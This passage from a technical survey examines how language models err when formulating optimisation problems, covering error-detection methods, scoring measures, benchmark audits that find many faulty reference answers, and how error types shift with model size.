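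Both detectors also checked the 6,292 real answers. OptArgus had an F1 score of 0.617 for detecting whether an answer contains an error, and the single prompt scored 0.521. For constraint errors, the scores were 0.579 and 0.504. For variable errors, the most common kind, they were only 0.495 and 0.328. A count based on either detector could therefore differ considerably from the experts' count, especially for variables. OptArgus also makes more calls to a language model, nearly six per answer in a test on the 484 correct answers.

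### Limits of the labels and the panel

The labels give only the family of each error, so the 9.1% covers all kinds of constraint error, not just omissions. The rate of constraint omission could still be higher than 9.1%, because the variable and implementation families also contain some omissions. In the small model that Liu and colleagues studied, missing constraints were between a fifth and a third of the constraint errors. If the same proportion held here, which is a guess, 2% to 3% of the answers would have a constraint omission in this family.

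Li and colleagues also do not report how many experts read each answer or how often the experts agreed. Agreement matters even for family labels, because one mistake can involve more than one family, as the lathe example showed.

Li and colleagues excluded GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models available at the time, because the 484 problems were too easy for them and would have produced too few errors to study. The rates in the table therefore do not describe these two models, which may still formulate harder problems incorrectly. Li and colleagues name OptMATH-Bench and MIPLIB-NL as examples of sets on which strong models can still fail. MIPLIB-NL, introduced in *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (2026), consists of industrial planning problems long used to test solvers.

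Other results support this caution. *OptiVerse*, a benchmark of 1,000 problems that extends to subjects such as optimal control and decisions under uncertainty, reports that even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 struggled to exceed 27% accuracy on its hard problems, mainly because of errors in the logic of the optimisation model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 51.2% of its answers right from a plain prompt. Strong models would therefore make plenty of errors to classify on harder problems, but Li and colleagues point out that such problems are much more expensive for experts to certify and label.

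The code and data for *OptArgus* were not public when the paper appeared in May 2026. Li and colleagues promised to release them once a conference or journal accepted it. The October study by Wu and colleagues, whose team shares members with Li's, comes with software for repairing formulations, but its list of released materials does not include the experts' labels. Without the labelled answers, other researchers cannot check the judgements or sort the 571 answers with constraint errors into those that omit a constraint and those that state one wrongly.

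## Formulations checked by program

In *OptArgus*, experts read 6,292 answers by hand, which is too slow for routine testing. A program can compare two formulations in seconds, but it needs a rule for deciding when two constraints are the same, and that rule affects how many omissions it finds.

### The NL4Opt declaration score

The organisers of the NL4Opt competition called each objective or constraint a "declaration". Their program put the declarations into a common form before comparing them with the reference, and it counted one error for each missing or extra one. With D for the number of declarations in a problem's reference, the score was:

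accuracy = 1 − [sum over problems of min(missing + extra, D)] ÷ [sum over problems of D]

The minimum caps the errors on each problem at D. *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models from Problem Descriptions* (2022), which introduced the score, explains that the cap prevents negative accuracy and stops single problems from weighing too heavily. But a wrong constraint counts as two errors and a missing one as only one, and the cap can make this difference look worse. The workshop problem has four declarations. An answer with wrong coefficients in both the wood and labour constraints has two missing and two extra declarations, so it scores 0, the same as a blank answer. An answer that leaves both constraints out scores 0.5, although it puts no limit on profit.

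The organisers' baseline system scored 0.610 and the winning team 0.899. After the competition, Ramamonjison and colleagues tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), which scored 0.927. Its score is not directly comparable with the teams', because their systems were given descriptions with the limits, parameters and other key phrases already labelled, while ChatGPT was given only the description. Experts also checked ChatGPT's formulations by hand.

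The paper ranks the model's common errors from most to least frequent: wrong coefficients in constraints, extra constraints, inequalities in the wrong direction, extra variables, missing constraints, and wrong coefficients in the objective. Missing constraints come fifth, so they can make up at most a fifth of all errors, or roughly 1.5 for every 100 required declarations. The paper gives no counts, and the problems are easy, but the order agrees with the later expert studies, in which language models stated constraints wrongly more often than they left them out.

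### Recall, precision and coefficient error

Constraint recall is the share of the required constraints that an answer contains, so one minus recall is the omission rate. Constraint precision is the share of the answer's own constraints that belong in the formulation, so it falls when the language model invents constraints. Neither ratio measures how far off the numbers in a constraint are. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) measures this with root mean squared error (RMSE). Its program puts the same sample plans into a generated constraint and its reference version, then measures how far apart the results are.

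Suppose a language model gives this answer to the workshop problem:

| Required constraint | In the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| wood: 4x + 3y ≤ 120 | 3x + 3y ≤ 120 | present, wrong coefficient |
| labour: 2x + y ≤ 50 | nothing | missing |
| demand: y ≤ 40 | y ≤ 40 | present |
| none | x ≥ 5 | extra |

The answer has two of the three required constraints, so recall is 2/3 and the omission rate is 1/3. Two of its own three constraints belong there, so precision is also 2/3. For the RMSE, take two plans, one with 10 tables and 10 chairs and one with 20 tables and no chairs. They need 70 and 80 units of wood, but the answer's constraint gives 60 for both, so the differences are 10 and 20. The demand constraint has no differences. The four squared differences average 125, and the square root is about 11.2. (The text of the paper describes a slightly different calculation from its formula,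 averaging the RMSEs of the separate constraints, which gives 7.9.)

All three measures depend on details of the comparison. If the program does not match 3x + 3y ≤ 120 with the wood constraint, recall drops to 1/3, and the omission rate counts an incorrect constraint as a missing one. The RMSE depends on how the constraint is scaled. An answer that correctly writes the wood constraint as 8x + 6y ≤ 240 would get an RMSE of about 32 by the same formula, nearly three times that of the wrong version, unless the program rescales it first.

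### Three models on four problems

Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5 and two small open models, DeepSeek Math 7B and LLaMA 3.1 8B. They chose four ComplexOR problems: filling a knapsack, assigning aircraft to routes, planning a cheap diet and scheduling aircraft landings. Six prompts, from a plain request to one that builds the formulation in stages, gave 24 answers per model. These averages come from the printed results:

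| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek Math | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint recall | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Constraint precision | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Constraint RMSE | 0.39 | 1.16 | 2.14 |
| Answers missing a constraint | 5 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Of these, correct optimal value | 5 | 6 | 1 |

By this count, GPT-5 left out about 7% of the required constraints and the small models about 13%. But the count includes some very minor omissions. On the diet problem, DeepSeek Math lost recall for not stating that food quantities cannot be negative. Refai and Ahmed solved the formulations with Gurobi, which assumes this by default, so the answers were still right. On the knapsack problem, LLaMA lost precision for stating the same kind of condition, because the reference formulation didn't include it. DeepSeek Math's low recall on aircraft assignment came from not declaring variables as binary,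 which this report counts as a variable error.

Of the 23 answers that lack a constraint, 12 are for the landing problem. Aircraft must land a minimum time apart, and the language models often handled only part of this rule or oversimplified it. GPT-5 reached full recall on this problem only with the prompt that had it compare three drafts and the prompt that had it build the formulation in stages.

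Of the 23 incomplete answers, 12 returned the correct optimal value to two decimal places. At least seven other answers had every required constraint but returned a wrong value. Three of these came from the landing problem, where the small models had left out variables, and four came from aircraft assignment.

Refai and Ahmed conclude that solver performance depends mainly on high constraint recall and low constraint RMSE, and that variable errors matter less. They base this largely on a correlation of 0.92 between RMSE and the optimality gap, the relative distance between an answer's optimal value and the correct one. Without one LLaMA answer on aircraft assignment, the correlation falls to about 0.18. That answer has an RMSE of 37.63 and a gap of 160 times the correct value, while no other reported gap exceeds 1.

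The evidence for recall is more robust. When that answer is removed, recall's correlation with the gap goes from −0.39 to about −0.48 (negative because higher recall goes with a smaller gap). But variable recall, the share of required variables that an answer contains, then has a correlation of about −0.77, which contradicts the claim that variables are secondary. This correlation also rests mostly on the landing problem, so it may reflect aircraft landings more than formulations in general.

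The RMSE also seems to count missing constraints a second time, although by definition it covers only constraints that are present. It is above zero in all 23 answers with a missing constraint and in only two of the other 49. The reference may have varied too. Recall on the landing problem is 0.75 in some answers, which implies four required constraints, and 0.66 in others, which implies three. The averages come from only four problems, with one answer per prompt, so they are best read as an illustration of the measures.

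### Testing whether two formulations are equivalent

Equivalence checking is meant to accept any correct formulation, however the language model writes it. OptiBench, by Zhuohan Wang and colleagues, turns each formulation into a graph. The variables and constraints are points, and a line labelled with the coefficient joins each variable to each constraint that uses it. Two formulations match if their graphs are the same apart from names and order, so a language model can call the number of chairs c and list the labour limit first without losing marks. If the program also rescales constraints to a standard form, it can accept 4x + 2y ≤ 100 for labour.

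A yes-or-no result doesn't identify the error. DualSchool, which tests whether language models can derive the dual of a linear program (a companion problem with the same optimal value), uses graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one formulation's graph into another's. If every change counts as one, correcting a wrong wood coefficient takes one edit, relabelling a line. Restoring a missing labour limit takes three, one for the point and two for its lines. The NL4Opt score instead penalises the wrong coefficient more than the missing limit.

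Graph comparison can also flag correct formulations as wrong. The version of the labour limit with an extra variable for unused hours, 2x + y + w = 50, produces a different graph but allows the same numbers of tables and chairs. The test also reports a mismatch if an answer omits the redundant limit of 40 chairs. Reporting this is useful if the formulation has to work with other data, because the limit may not be redundant there.

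### Programs that compile but miss the reference value

A large test shows how much a simpler structural check can miss. Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *NLData2Opt*, rewrote problems from NLP4LP and MAMO so that the numbers sit in separate tables. In some versions the language model also has to ignore irrelevant data, calculate a number from others or forecast it from past values. Ten language models and three specialised methods wrote the formulations in AMPL, a language for optimisation modelling. These are four of the nine settings:

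| Setting | Compiled | Matched the reference value | Compiled programs that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the text | 51% | 23% | 55% |
| Numbers in tables | 45% | 22% | 51% |
| A number to calculate | 42% | 8% | 81% |
| One number to forecast | 37% | 7% | 81% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that every matching program compiled. The percentages pool strong and weak systems, so they don't describe any single system. Some of the small models produced hardly any working programs.

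Liu, Atarashi and colleagues compare structure by counting the sets, parameters, variables, constraints and objectives in the answer and in the reference, then calculating an F1 score from how closely the counts agree. This score ignores the content of the constraints. An answer to a workshop problem would still get a perfect 1 if it required at least 50 hours of labour instead of at most 50, or if it replaced the labour limit with an invented constraint. On the text version of NLP4LP, GPT-4o scored 0.968 for structure but 0.150 for its objective values.

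Even the score for objective values penalises omissions only lightly. It is 1 minus the relative error, so an answer to the workshop problem that omits the labour limit, and therefore returns 1500 instead of 1350, would score 0.89 out of 1.

A stricter check requires the answer to match the reference in its constraint relations (≤, ≥ or =) and in whether it maximises or minimises, but ignores the numbers. When a number had to be calculated, Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 57% of the NLP4LP problems and 44% of the MAMO ComplexLP problems. A missing constraint would cause a failure, but so would an extra constraint or an equivalent rewriting, so these figures do not measure how often constraints are omitted either.

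The errors the paper describes include superfluous and incorrect constraints as well as omissions. When a total had to be added up from its parts, some language models wrote several false constraints instead of one correct one. For example, one prompt replaces 300 school lunches with lunches for 150 boys and 150 girls. A formulation should still require 300 lunches in all, and requiring 300 for each group would be wrong even though nothing is missing. Other models calculated the total correctly but then added irrelevant constraints that ruled out good plans.

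### Changing an input and watching the optimum

All these comparisons need a reference formulation or at least a correct value, which a user with a new problem does not have. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, look for missing constraints without one. If a formulation contains the labour limit, cutting the supply of labour to almost nothing should ruin the workshop's profit. If profit stays the same, the limit is probably missing. The test works as follows:

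1. A language model reads the description and lists the required constraints, with the number that governs each, such as 50 hours for labour.
2. The solver runs the generated code with the original numbers, and the program records the optimal value.
3. The program multiplies one governing number by an extreme factor, which is 0.001 for a capacity, 100 for a demand and 0.01 for most others, and solves the problem again.
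4. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, the program reports the constraint as probably missing. A change above 30%, or an infeasible problem, means that it is present. Anything in between counts as uncertain.

In the workshop, the test gives these results for two of the constraints:

| Number changed | If the constraint is present | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, 50 to 0.05 | 1350 falls to 0: present | 1500 stays the same: missing |
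| Chair limit, 40 to 0.04 | 1350 falls to 1250, or 7%: uncertain | 1350 stays the same: missing |

The perturbation test detects the missing chair limit in the second row, which objective-value match cannot do, because nothing in the code responds to the changed number. But it does not detect a wrong coefficient. If the code uses 3 units of wood per table instead of 4, cutting the wood supply still reduces profit to zero, so the constraint passes. A second test changes costs and revenues in the same way to find missing terms in the objective.

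The language model that lists the constraints can also cause errors. The chair limit is a limit on demand, so the model might label it "demand", and the program would then raise it from 40 to 4,000. The optimum would stay at 1350, and the test would wrongly report the constraint as missing. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) raises the related objection that changing the capacity requires knowing which number in the program is the capacity. In its method, the language model writes a table of each number's role before writing any code, and a program then checks the table.

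Constraints that contain no number to change are harder to check. Examples are the rule that water entering a reservoir must also leave it, and the link between switching on a power plant and paying for its start. Problem descriptions also tend to leave such constraints unstated, so the language model may not list them.

After a warning, a language model revises the code. Lian and colleagues discard any revision that moves the optimal value by more than 4%, to guard against harmful repairs, but this rule can also discard correct ones. Restoring the workshop's labour limit moves the value from 1500 to 1350, a change of 10%, so the system would detect the omission, repair it and then discard the repair. It would keep a restored chair limit, which leaves the value unchanged.

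*ORSMT* (2026) reports that ReLoop passed many faulty answers. *ORSMT* uses a logical solver to look for differences between the mathematics a language model writes and the code meant to implement it. In 1,114 of the 1,905 answers with a difference, the code allowed decisions that the mathematics ruled out, as can happen when the code omits a constraint or declares an integer variable continuous. ReLoop judged 1,109 of these answers and passed 1,090, or 98%. *ORSMT* calls these "execution passes", so they may reflect only ReLoop's first check, that the code runs and returns a solution, and not the perturbation test.

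### RetailOpt-190

Lian and colleagues also built a dataset of 190 problems in which many constraints interact. In each problem, a retailer plans orders over several periods, typically for three to five products and with 10 to 30 constraints on matters such as storage, shelf life and delivery times. For example, a long delivery time forces the retailer to order early, but a short shelf life limits how early it can order. The team wrote reference formulations for 38 basic problems by hand and made five versions of each by varying the numbers by up to 15%.

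DeepSeek-V3.2 had the widest gap between running and being correct, in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026). It produced a feasible solution for 173 of 190 problems (91.1%) but a correct answer for only one (0.5%). Nearly all the failures were silent errors, but the gap doesn't show how many came from missing constraints. The five versions of each basic problem share one structure, and all 190 problems concern retail stock, so a single recurring misreading could make a model fail many of them.

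With ReLoop, the strongest model, which Peran and colleagues name as Claude Opus, went from 43 correct answers out of 190 (22.6%) to 59 (31.1%). The number of programs that ran rose from 137 (72.1%) to all 190. Programs that ran but gave wrong answers increased from 94 to 131, because ReLoop got every crashing program to run but corrected far fewer formulations.

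## Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Most of the error studies start from answers marked wrong because they disagree with the benchmark. Two teams of experts checked the benchmarks, and both found faults in about half of the problems in IndustryOR. A language model can therefore formulate a faulty problem correctly and still have its answer counted as an error.

### Two audits

Xiao and colleagues had eleven experts look for errors in seven datasets, and at least three experts cross-checked each error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *OptiMind* that operations-research faculty and doctoral students checked each of three harder datasets four times over a month.

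| Dataset | Problems | Faulty, Xiao and colleagues | Faulty, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | at least 26.4% | – |
| MAMO EasyLP | 652 | at least 8.13% | – |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 211 | at least 23.7% | 51% |
| IndustryOR | 100 | at least 54.0% | 50% |
| OptiBench (ReSocratic) | 605 | at least 16.0% | – |
| NLP4LP | 269 | at least 21.7% | – |
| ComplexOR | 37 | at least 24.3% | – |
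| OptMATH-Bench | 166 | – | 41% |

Xiao and colleagues name three causes of benchmark errors: logical errors in the problem description, poorly defined parameters that make the problem unsolvable, and incorrect reference answers. They don't report how common each cause is. Zhang and colleagues give counts in a table, where one problem can appear in several rows.

| Fault | IndustryOR | ComplexLP | OptMATH-Bench |
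|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 25 | 42 | 10 |
| Missing data | 0 | 15 | 48 |
| Whole numbers or fractions | 4 | 43 | 0 |
| Ambiguous in other ways | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| Underspecified | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Inconsistent | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Infeasible | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tied to a specific solver | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Problems with any fault | 50 | 106 | 68 |

The two audits found similar numbers of faulty problems in IndustryOR, 54 and 50 out of 100, but their lists may have as few as four problems in common. On ComplexLP, the error rate from the second audit is more than twice that from the first.

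The two error rates probably differ mainly because the teams counted different things. Xiao and colleagues counted errors, while Zhang and colleagues counted every problem that needed correction or clarification, including the 43 in ComplexLP where the choice between whole numbers and fractions caused trouble. Without those 43, about 30% of ComplexLP is still faulty, not far above the 23.7% that Xiao and colleagues give as a minimum.

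Xiao and colleagues may also have removed more than that minimum. *OptiSkill* (2026) uses a 111-problem version of ComplexLP and a 42-problem version of IndustryOR, and several accuracies that Xiao and colleagues report on their cleaned sets fit these sizes (59.5% is 66 of 111, and 42.9% is 18 of 42). If these are the same sets, the team removed 100 of the 211 ComplexLP problems, or 47%, and the audits roughly agree on ComplexLP too.

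### A problem with four defensible answers

Zhang and colleagues use an IndustryOR problem to illustrate the choice between whole numbers and fractions. A company makes two products, A and B, which earn £30 and £10 a unit. A unit of A takes 6 hours to make and a unit of B takes 3, and the company has 40 hours a week. It must make at least three times as many units of B as of A. A unit of A needs four times the storage space of a unit of B, and the company can store at most four units of A a week.

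A reader could assume whole units, since nobody sells a third of a product. But the company could finish a half-made unit the following week, so fractions are defensible too. The storage sentence is also ambiguous. It may limit only A, or it may describe a shared store with room for four units of A or 16 of B, which gives the constraint 4A + B ≤ 16. Solving all four versions gives four optimal values:

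| | Fractions allowed | Whole units only |
|---|---|---|
| Storage limits only A | 160 (2⅔ of A, 8 of B) | 150 (2 of A, 9 of B) |
| A and B share the store | 146.67 (1⅓ of A, 10⅔ of B) | 140 (1 of A, 11 of B) |

The benchmark's original answer was 146.667, and the corrected answer is 160. Both allow fractions, so the correction changed the reading of the storage sentence but did not address whether units must be whole. A language model that requires whole units failed before the correction, and it still fails if 160 is the only accepted value. The released files can list several accepted values for one problem, but the printed example has one. Anyone classifying that failure would probably record a variable error.

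Under Liu and colleagues' lenient rule on variable types, the whole-unit answer here would count as correct, but only if it also followed the reference's interpretation of the storage sentence.

### Constraints missing from the text

Four nonlinear problems in OptMATH-Bench mention "12 linear constraints" but give the numbers for only one or two. A language model would have to invent the others, so a faithful answer would lack ten or eleven of the constraints in a complete reference formulation. The study by Yang and colleagues counts every missing element. Under that rule, one such problem would add as many omissions as ten answers that each forget one constraint.

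Problem 35 in the same dataset has a less conspicuous error. It asks which towers to select so that they cover a set of regions, but it doesn't say which regions each tower covers. The formulation needs a constraint for each region, requiring that at least one tower covering it be selected, and nobody can write those constraints from the description. In the reservoir problem discussed earlier, by contrast, a reader who knows how water behaves can infer the missing balance rule.

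OpenAI's reasoning models often make up plausible figures when a description lacks them. Zhang and colleagues used such figures to fill in the incomplete descriptions, then checked the results by hand.

### How many failures were false

The clearest evidence of false errors comes from testing one language model on the benchmarks before and after they were cleaned. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, scored 40% to 60% on the original releases and 70% to 90% on the corrected sets, using the same inference strategy. If the lowest scores in the two ranges come from the same benchmark, and so do the highest, the corrections removed between half and three quarters of the model's failures.

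Some of the corrections added missing data or clearer wording, which made the problem easier to formulate, so not all of those failures were correct formulations that the benchmark had wrongly rejected. The corrected OptMATH-Bench also leaves out the nonlinear problems, which may explain part of the gain on that set. GPT-OSS-20B's first answers are right on 34% of the nonlinear problems and 67% of the linear ones.

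The original scores for GPT-OSS-20B were too low, yet Peran and colleagues conclude from the audit by Xiao and colleagues that published accuracies are "optimistic upper bounds". A wrong reference value causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, and it raises a score only when a mistaken answer happens to produce the same wrong value.

The share of recorded failures that are correct formulations also grows as language models improve. Suppose that 25 of 100 reference answers are wrong, as in IndustryOR, that no model answer matches a wrong reference, and that a model formulates 80% of problems correctly, whether or not the reference is right. It is marked wrong on all 25 problems with wrong references and on 15 of the others, so 20 of its 40 recorded failures are correct formulations. A model that formulates 96% correctly has 28 recorded failures, of which 24 are correct formulations, so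 a study of its errors would mostly be classifying mistakes in the benchmark.

Faulty problems can also hide omissions. IndustryOR's problem 46 was infeasible but had a reference value of 472.3. A correct formulation returns no value, so a formulation could match the reference only if it changed the data or dropped or loosened a constraint.

A staffing problem in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows how this can happen. A computer lab needs exactly one of six students on duty for 14 hours a day, and no student may work more than two shifts a week. Given the students' available hours, three of the five days need at least three students each and the other two need at least two each. That makes at least 13 shifts, but six students can work only 12. The complete formulation therefore has no solution, while one that omits the two-shift limit gives a sensible-looking rota.

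After the cleaning, a matching value seems to be a better sign of a correct formulation. The experts read 30 randomly chosen answers that matched the corrected values, all from their own trained model, and found all 30 formulations correct. Because the sample is small, up to about 10% of matching answers could still have wrong formulations.

### Which kinds of error a faulty benchmark inflates

Neither audit measured how faulty problems change the mix of error labels, so the table is inferred from the kinds of fault and how the studies assign labels.

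| Fault in the benchmark | What a reasonable answer does | Likely false label |
|---|---|---|
| Variable type left open | chooses the other type | variable error |
| Figures missing | invents them | parameter error |
| Data for a constraint missing | leaves the constraint out | constraint omission |
| Reference lacks a required constraint | includes it | superfluous constraint |
| Constraints contradict one another | returns no plan | incorrect constraint or coding error |
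| Objective missing or contradictory | chooses one | objective error |
| Reference value wrong, description sound | returns the right value | any |

The last row is the hardest to predict. A careful expert would find nothing wrong with the answer, but an annotator who trusts the reference and must choose one cause for every failure would have to name an error. The annotator would probably blame a constraint, because a formulation usually has more constraints than objectives.

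The effect should therefore vary between datasets. The 43 ComplexLP problems in the row for whole numbers and fractions would mainly inflate the count of variable errors. The 48 OptMATH-Bench problems with missing data would inflate the counts of parameter errors and omissions. IndustryOR's 25 wrong reference answers could inflate the count in any category.

The error studies also differ in how much benchmark errors could affect their results. Li and colleagues used only expert-certified problems, so faulty references do not explain their high rate of variable errors. Liu and colleagues used a version of IndustryOR that another team had corrected, and they also applied their lenient rule. The *OptiTree* results cover all 100 IndustryOR problems. If they come from the original release, errors in the benchmark may have caused many of the failures blamed on constraints.

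Faulty answers can also cause real errors when they are in training data. Zhang and colleagues found that 180 of the 2,700 problems in OR-Instruct, the training set that goes with IndustryOR, lacked data. They had a larger model solve the problems 64 times each, and the majority answer differed from the original for 602 of them. GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy on the corrected benchmarks fell from 68.2% to 57.9% after training on the original versions of OR-Instruct and the OptMATH training set, but rose from 68.2% to 81.7% after training on the cleaned versions. The larger model also wrote the cleaned solutions, so better explanations may account for part of the difference.

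### The cleaned versions

At least four cleaned versions of these datasets are now in use. The table gives the number of problems in each. The sizes for Xiao and colleagues come from *OptiSkill* and rely on the assumption explained above.

| Version | NL4Opt | EasyLP | ComplexLP | IndustryOR | OptMATH-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 289 | 652 | 211 | 100 | 166 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 213 | 545 | 111 | 42 | – |
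| *Solver-Informed RL* | 245 | 652 | 203 | 100 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | – | – | – | 83 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | – | 210 | 99 | 130 |

The versions differ in size and in how they handle faulty problems. Xiao and colleagues label these problems "error" and leave them out of their tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues repair nearly all of them. *Solver-Informed RL* also repairs questions and answers, mainly in NL4Opt and IndustryOR. It lists 211 ComplexLP problems, but the corrected release that *Beyond Verified Answers* uses has 203. Zhang and colleagues refer to 469 validated problems in their three sets, but their released files contain 439 rows, two of them blank.

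Later papers use one of these versions or make their own. *SAC-Opt* (2025) uses the sets from Xiao and colleagues, while *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) makes its own corrections to the reference answers of several travelling-salesman problems in ComplexLP.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the same language models on the rival versions. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct, without hints. The last column is for a 32-billion-parameter model that the *Solver-Informed RL* team trained specifically for optimisation modelling.

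| Dataset and version | GPT-5 | o4-mini | GPT-OSS-20B | SIRL-Gurobi32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR, Zhang and colleagues | 82.7 | 72.4 | 66.2 | 49.3 |
| IndustryOR, *Solver-Informed RL* | 69.7 | 61.3 | 54.3 | 29.3 |
| IndustryOR, Yang and colleagues | 68.3 | 66.3 | 59.9 | 38.9 |
| IndustryOR, Xiao and colleagues | 66.7 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| ComplexLP, Zhang and colleagues | 87.9 | 76.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
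| ComplexLP, *Solver-Informed RL* | 72.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 53.1 |
| ComplexLP, Xiao and colleagues | 65.8 | 58.6 | 68.1 | 83.1 |

Even the ranking of models depends on the version of the benchmark. GPT-5 leads the specialised model by 24 points on ComplexLP as cleaned by Zhang and colleagues, but trails it by 17 on the version by Xiao and colleagues. Scores and error breakdowns from different versions cannot be compared, because each version keeps different problems and accepts different answers.

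GPT-5's scores on the two versions of IndustryOR differ by 13 points, and outright mistakes in the versions don't seem to explain all of that difference. Zhang and colleagues document five remaining faults in the *Solver-Informed RL* version, which could move a score by about five points. Clearer wording and the acceptance of several answers may account for much of the rest.

The effect of hints also suggests that scores depend partly on conventions for reading the problem descriptions. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models their experts' advice on common mistakes for each class of problem, GPT-5 rose from 65.8% to 85.6% on Xiao and colleagues' version of ComplexLP, while the specialised model fell from 83.1% to 77.0%. The hints were based on recurring errors, which the team says include assuming whole numbers where a description specifies only continuous quantities. Such advice can correct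 a real mistake, but where the description is ambiguous, it may only show the language model which reading matches the benchmark's answer.

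## How errors change with model size and reasoning

A stronger language model may fail less often, make different kinds of mistake, or both. Most comparisons report only accuracy, so they don't show which kinds of mistake each model makes. The few that also sort the failures suggest that small models often get the structure of a formulation wrong or write code that doesn't run, while strong models mostly put wrong numbers into the right structure. None of them counts omitted constraints separately for different sizes of one model family, or for a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart.

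### Size and the failure rate

Yang and colleagues ran ORThought, their prompting system, on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. On linear and pure integer problems, the success rate rose fastest between 1.7B and 4B. On mixed-integer and nonlinear problems, the small models solved nothing, and the main jump came between 8B and 14B. Success rates rose little between 4B and 8B and between 14B and 32B.

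Yang and colleagues suggest that some reasoning abilities may appear only above a certain model size. The evidence for a threshold is weak because their four datasets contain just 26 mixed-integer and 20 nonlinear problems, compared with 411 of the easier kinds. Solving five more nonlinear problems would raise the success rate on that kind by 25 points. They also found a jump between 8B and 14B on the 80 problems they class as small, which have up to about 25 variables, but some of these may be the same mixed-integer and nonlinear problems.

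Models with specialised training also improve with size. Liu and colleagues list published results for two training methods, SIRL and OptMATH, each applied to Qwen2.5 models of 7B and 32B. Across six benchmarks, SIRL averages 60.2% at 7B and 68.2% at 32B, while OptMATH averages 55.8% and 62.0%. The larger model therefore failed about a fifth less often with SIRL and a seventh less often with OptMATH. The gains were largest on hard benchmarks. SIRL's score rose from 30.5% to 45.8% on OptMATH-Bench but only from 96.3% to 98.0% on NL4Opt.

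Training can matter as much as size. Liu and colleagues removed 28% of the 7B Qwen2.5 model's failures by training it with their own method, without adding any weights. A newer model isn't always better. In their tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 37.3%, against 48.4% for the older Qwen2.5-7B, although they ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. The same training raised Qwen3-8B to 68.3%, ahead of the trained Qwen2.5 model. Qwen3-8B's low score before training may have been due more to errors in writing solver code than to errors in formulation, since Li and colleagues found that implementation errors were the most common fault in its answers.

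Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, give more direct evidence that small models struggle with code. They generate problems of adjustable size in ten standard classes, such as inventory planning and the travelling-salesman problem, and measure how often each model's code runs:

| Model | Inventory | Knapsack | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
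| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 99.6% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.8% | 100.0% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.5% | 99.6% | 83.1% |

The untrained Qwen3-4B did better on the smallest problems when it worked out the answer in words than when it wrote code for a solver, so its low scores with a solver understate how well it understood the problems. This agrees with the expert review by Li and colleagues, in which most of Qwen3-4B's formulations were sound but most of its code was not.

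### How much of a failed formulation is wrong

A larger model's failed answers may also be closer to correct. Liu and colleagues measured the error ratio, the share of components wrong or missing in a failed answer. It averaged 33% for Qwen2.5-7B and 29% across 100 failures from DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights.

Going by averages on the six benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 fails less often than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its failures are nearly as bad. DeepSeek-V3 gets 35.5% of answers wrong and Qwen2.5-7B gets 51.6% wrong, so DeepSeek-V3's failure rate is almost a third lower, while its error ratio is only about an eighth lower.

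Even the four-point difference may come from the size of the failed problems rather than from better formulation. A large model tends to solve the easy problems and fail on the harder ones, which often have more components. The original workshop problem has two variables, one objective and three constraints, so one wrong constraint gives a ratio of 1 in 6, or 17%. The same mistake in a problem with 20 components gives 5%. The ratio can therefore fall even if the model makes as many mistakes in each failed problem. The difference may also be partly chance. If the ratios of single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on the difference is about five or six points. To remove the effect of problem size, the judge would have to compare the two models on problems that both failed.

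### From wrong structure to wrong numbers

*Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the mix of errors changes. It divides the task into choosing the structure of the formulation and "binding", which means putting every number from the description in its proper place. In the workshop problem, knowing that the formulation needs a limit on labour is part of the structure, while writing that a table takes 2 hours, a chair takes 1 hour and the week has 50 hours is binding.

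Gao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B on 1,012 resource-allocation problems from their benchmark, Text2Opt-Bench. The problems are similar to the workshop's and have 2 to 20 variables. A program generated random numbers for each problem and solved it, and GPT-5 then wrote a description containing all the numbers. Nearly all of the 0.5B model's failures were structural, while 86% of the 32B model's failures were binding errors.

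A program classified the failures by counting the variables and constraints in the solver's model and comparing the counts with the reference. If either count was wrong, the failure was structural. If both were right but the optimal value was wrong, it was a binding error. Code that crashed formed a third group.

The table gives results for nine models on 248 of the problems. The numbers of answers are calculated from the printed percentages.

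| Model | Failures | Structural | Binding | Crashed | Binding errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 64.0% |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 0 | 32 | 6 | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 1 | 29 | 18 | 60.4% |
| o4-mini | 49 | 0 | 37 | 7 | 75.5% |
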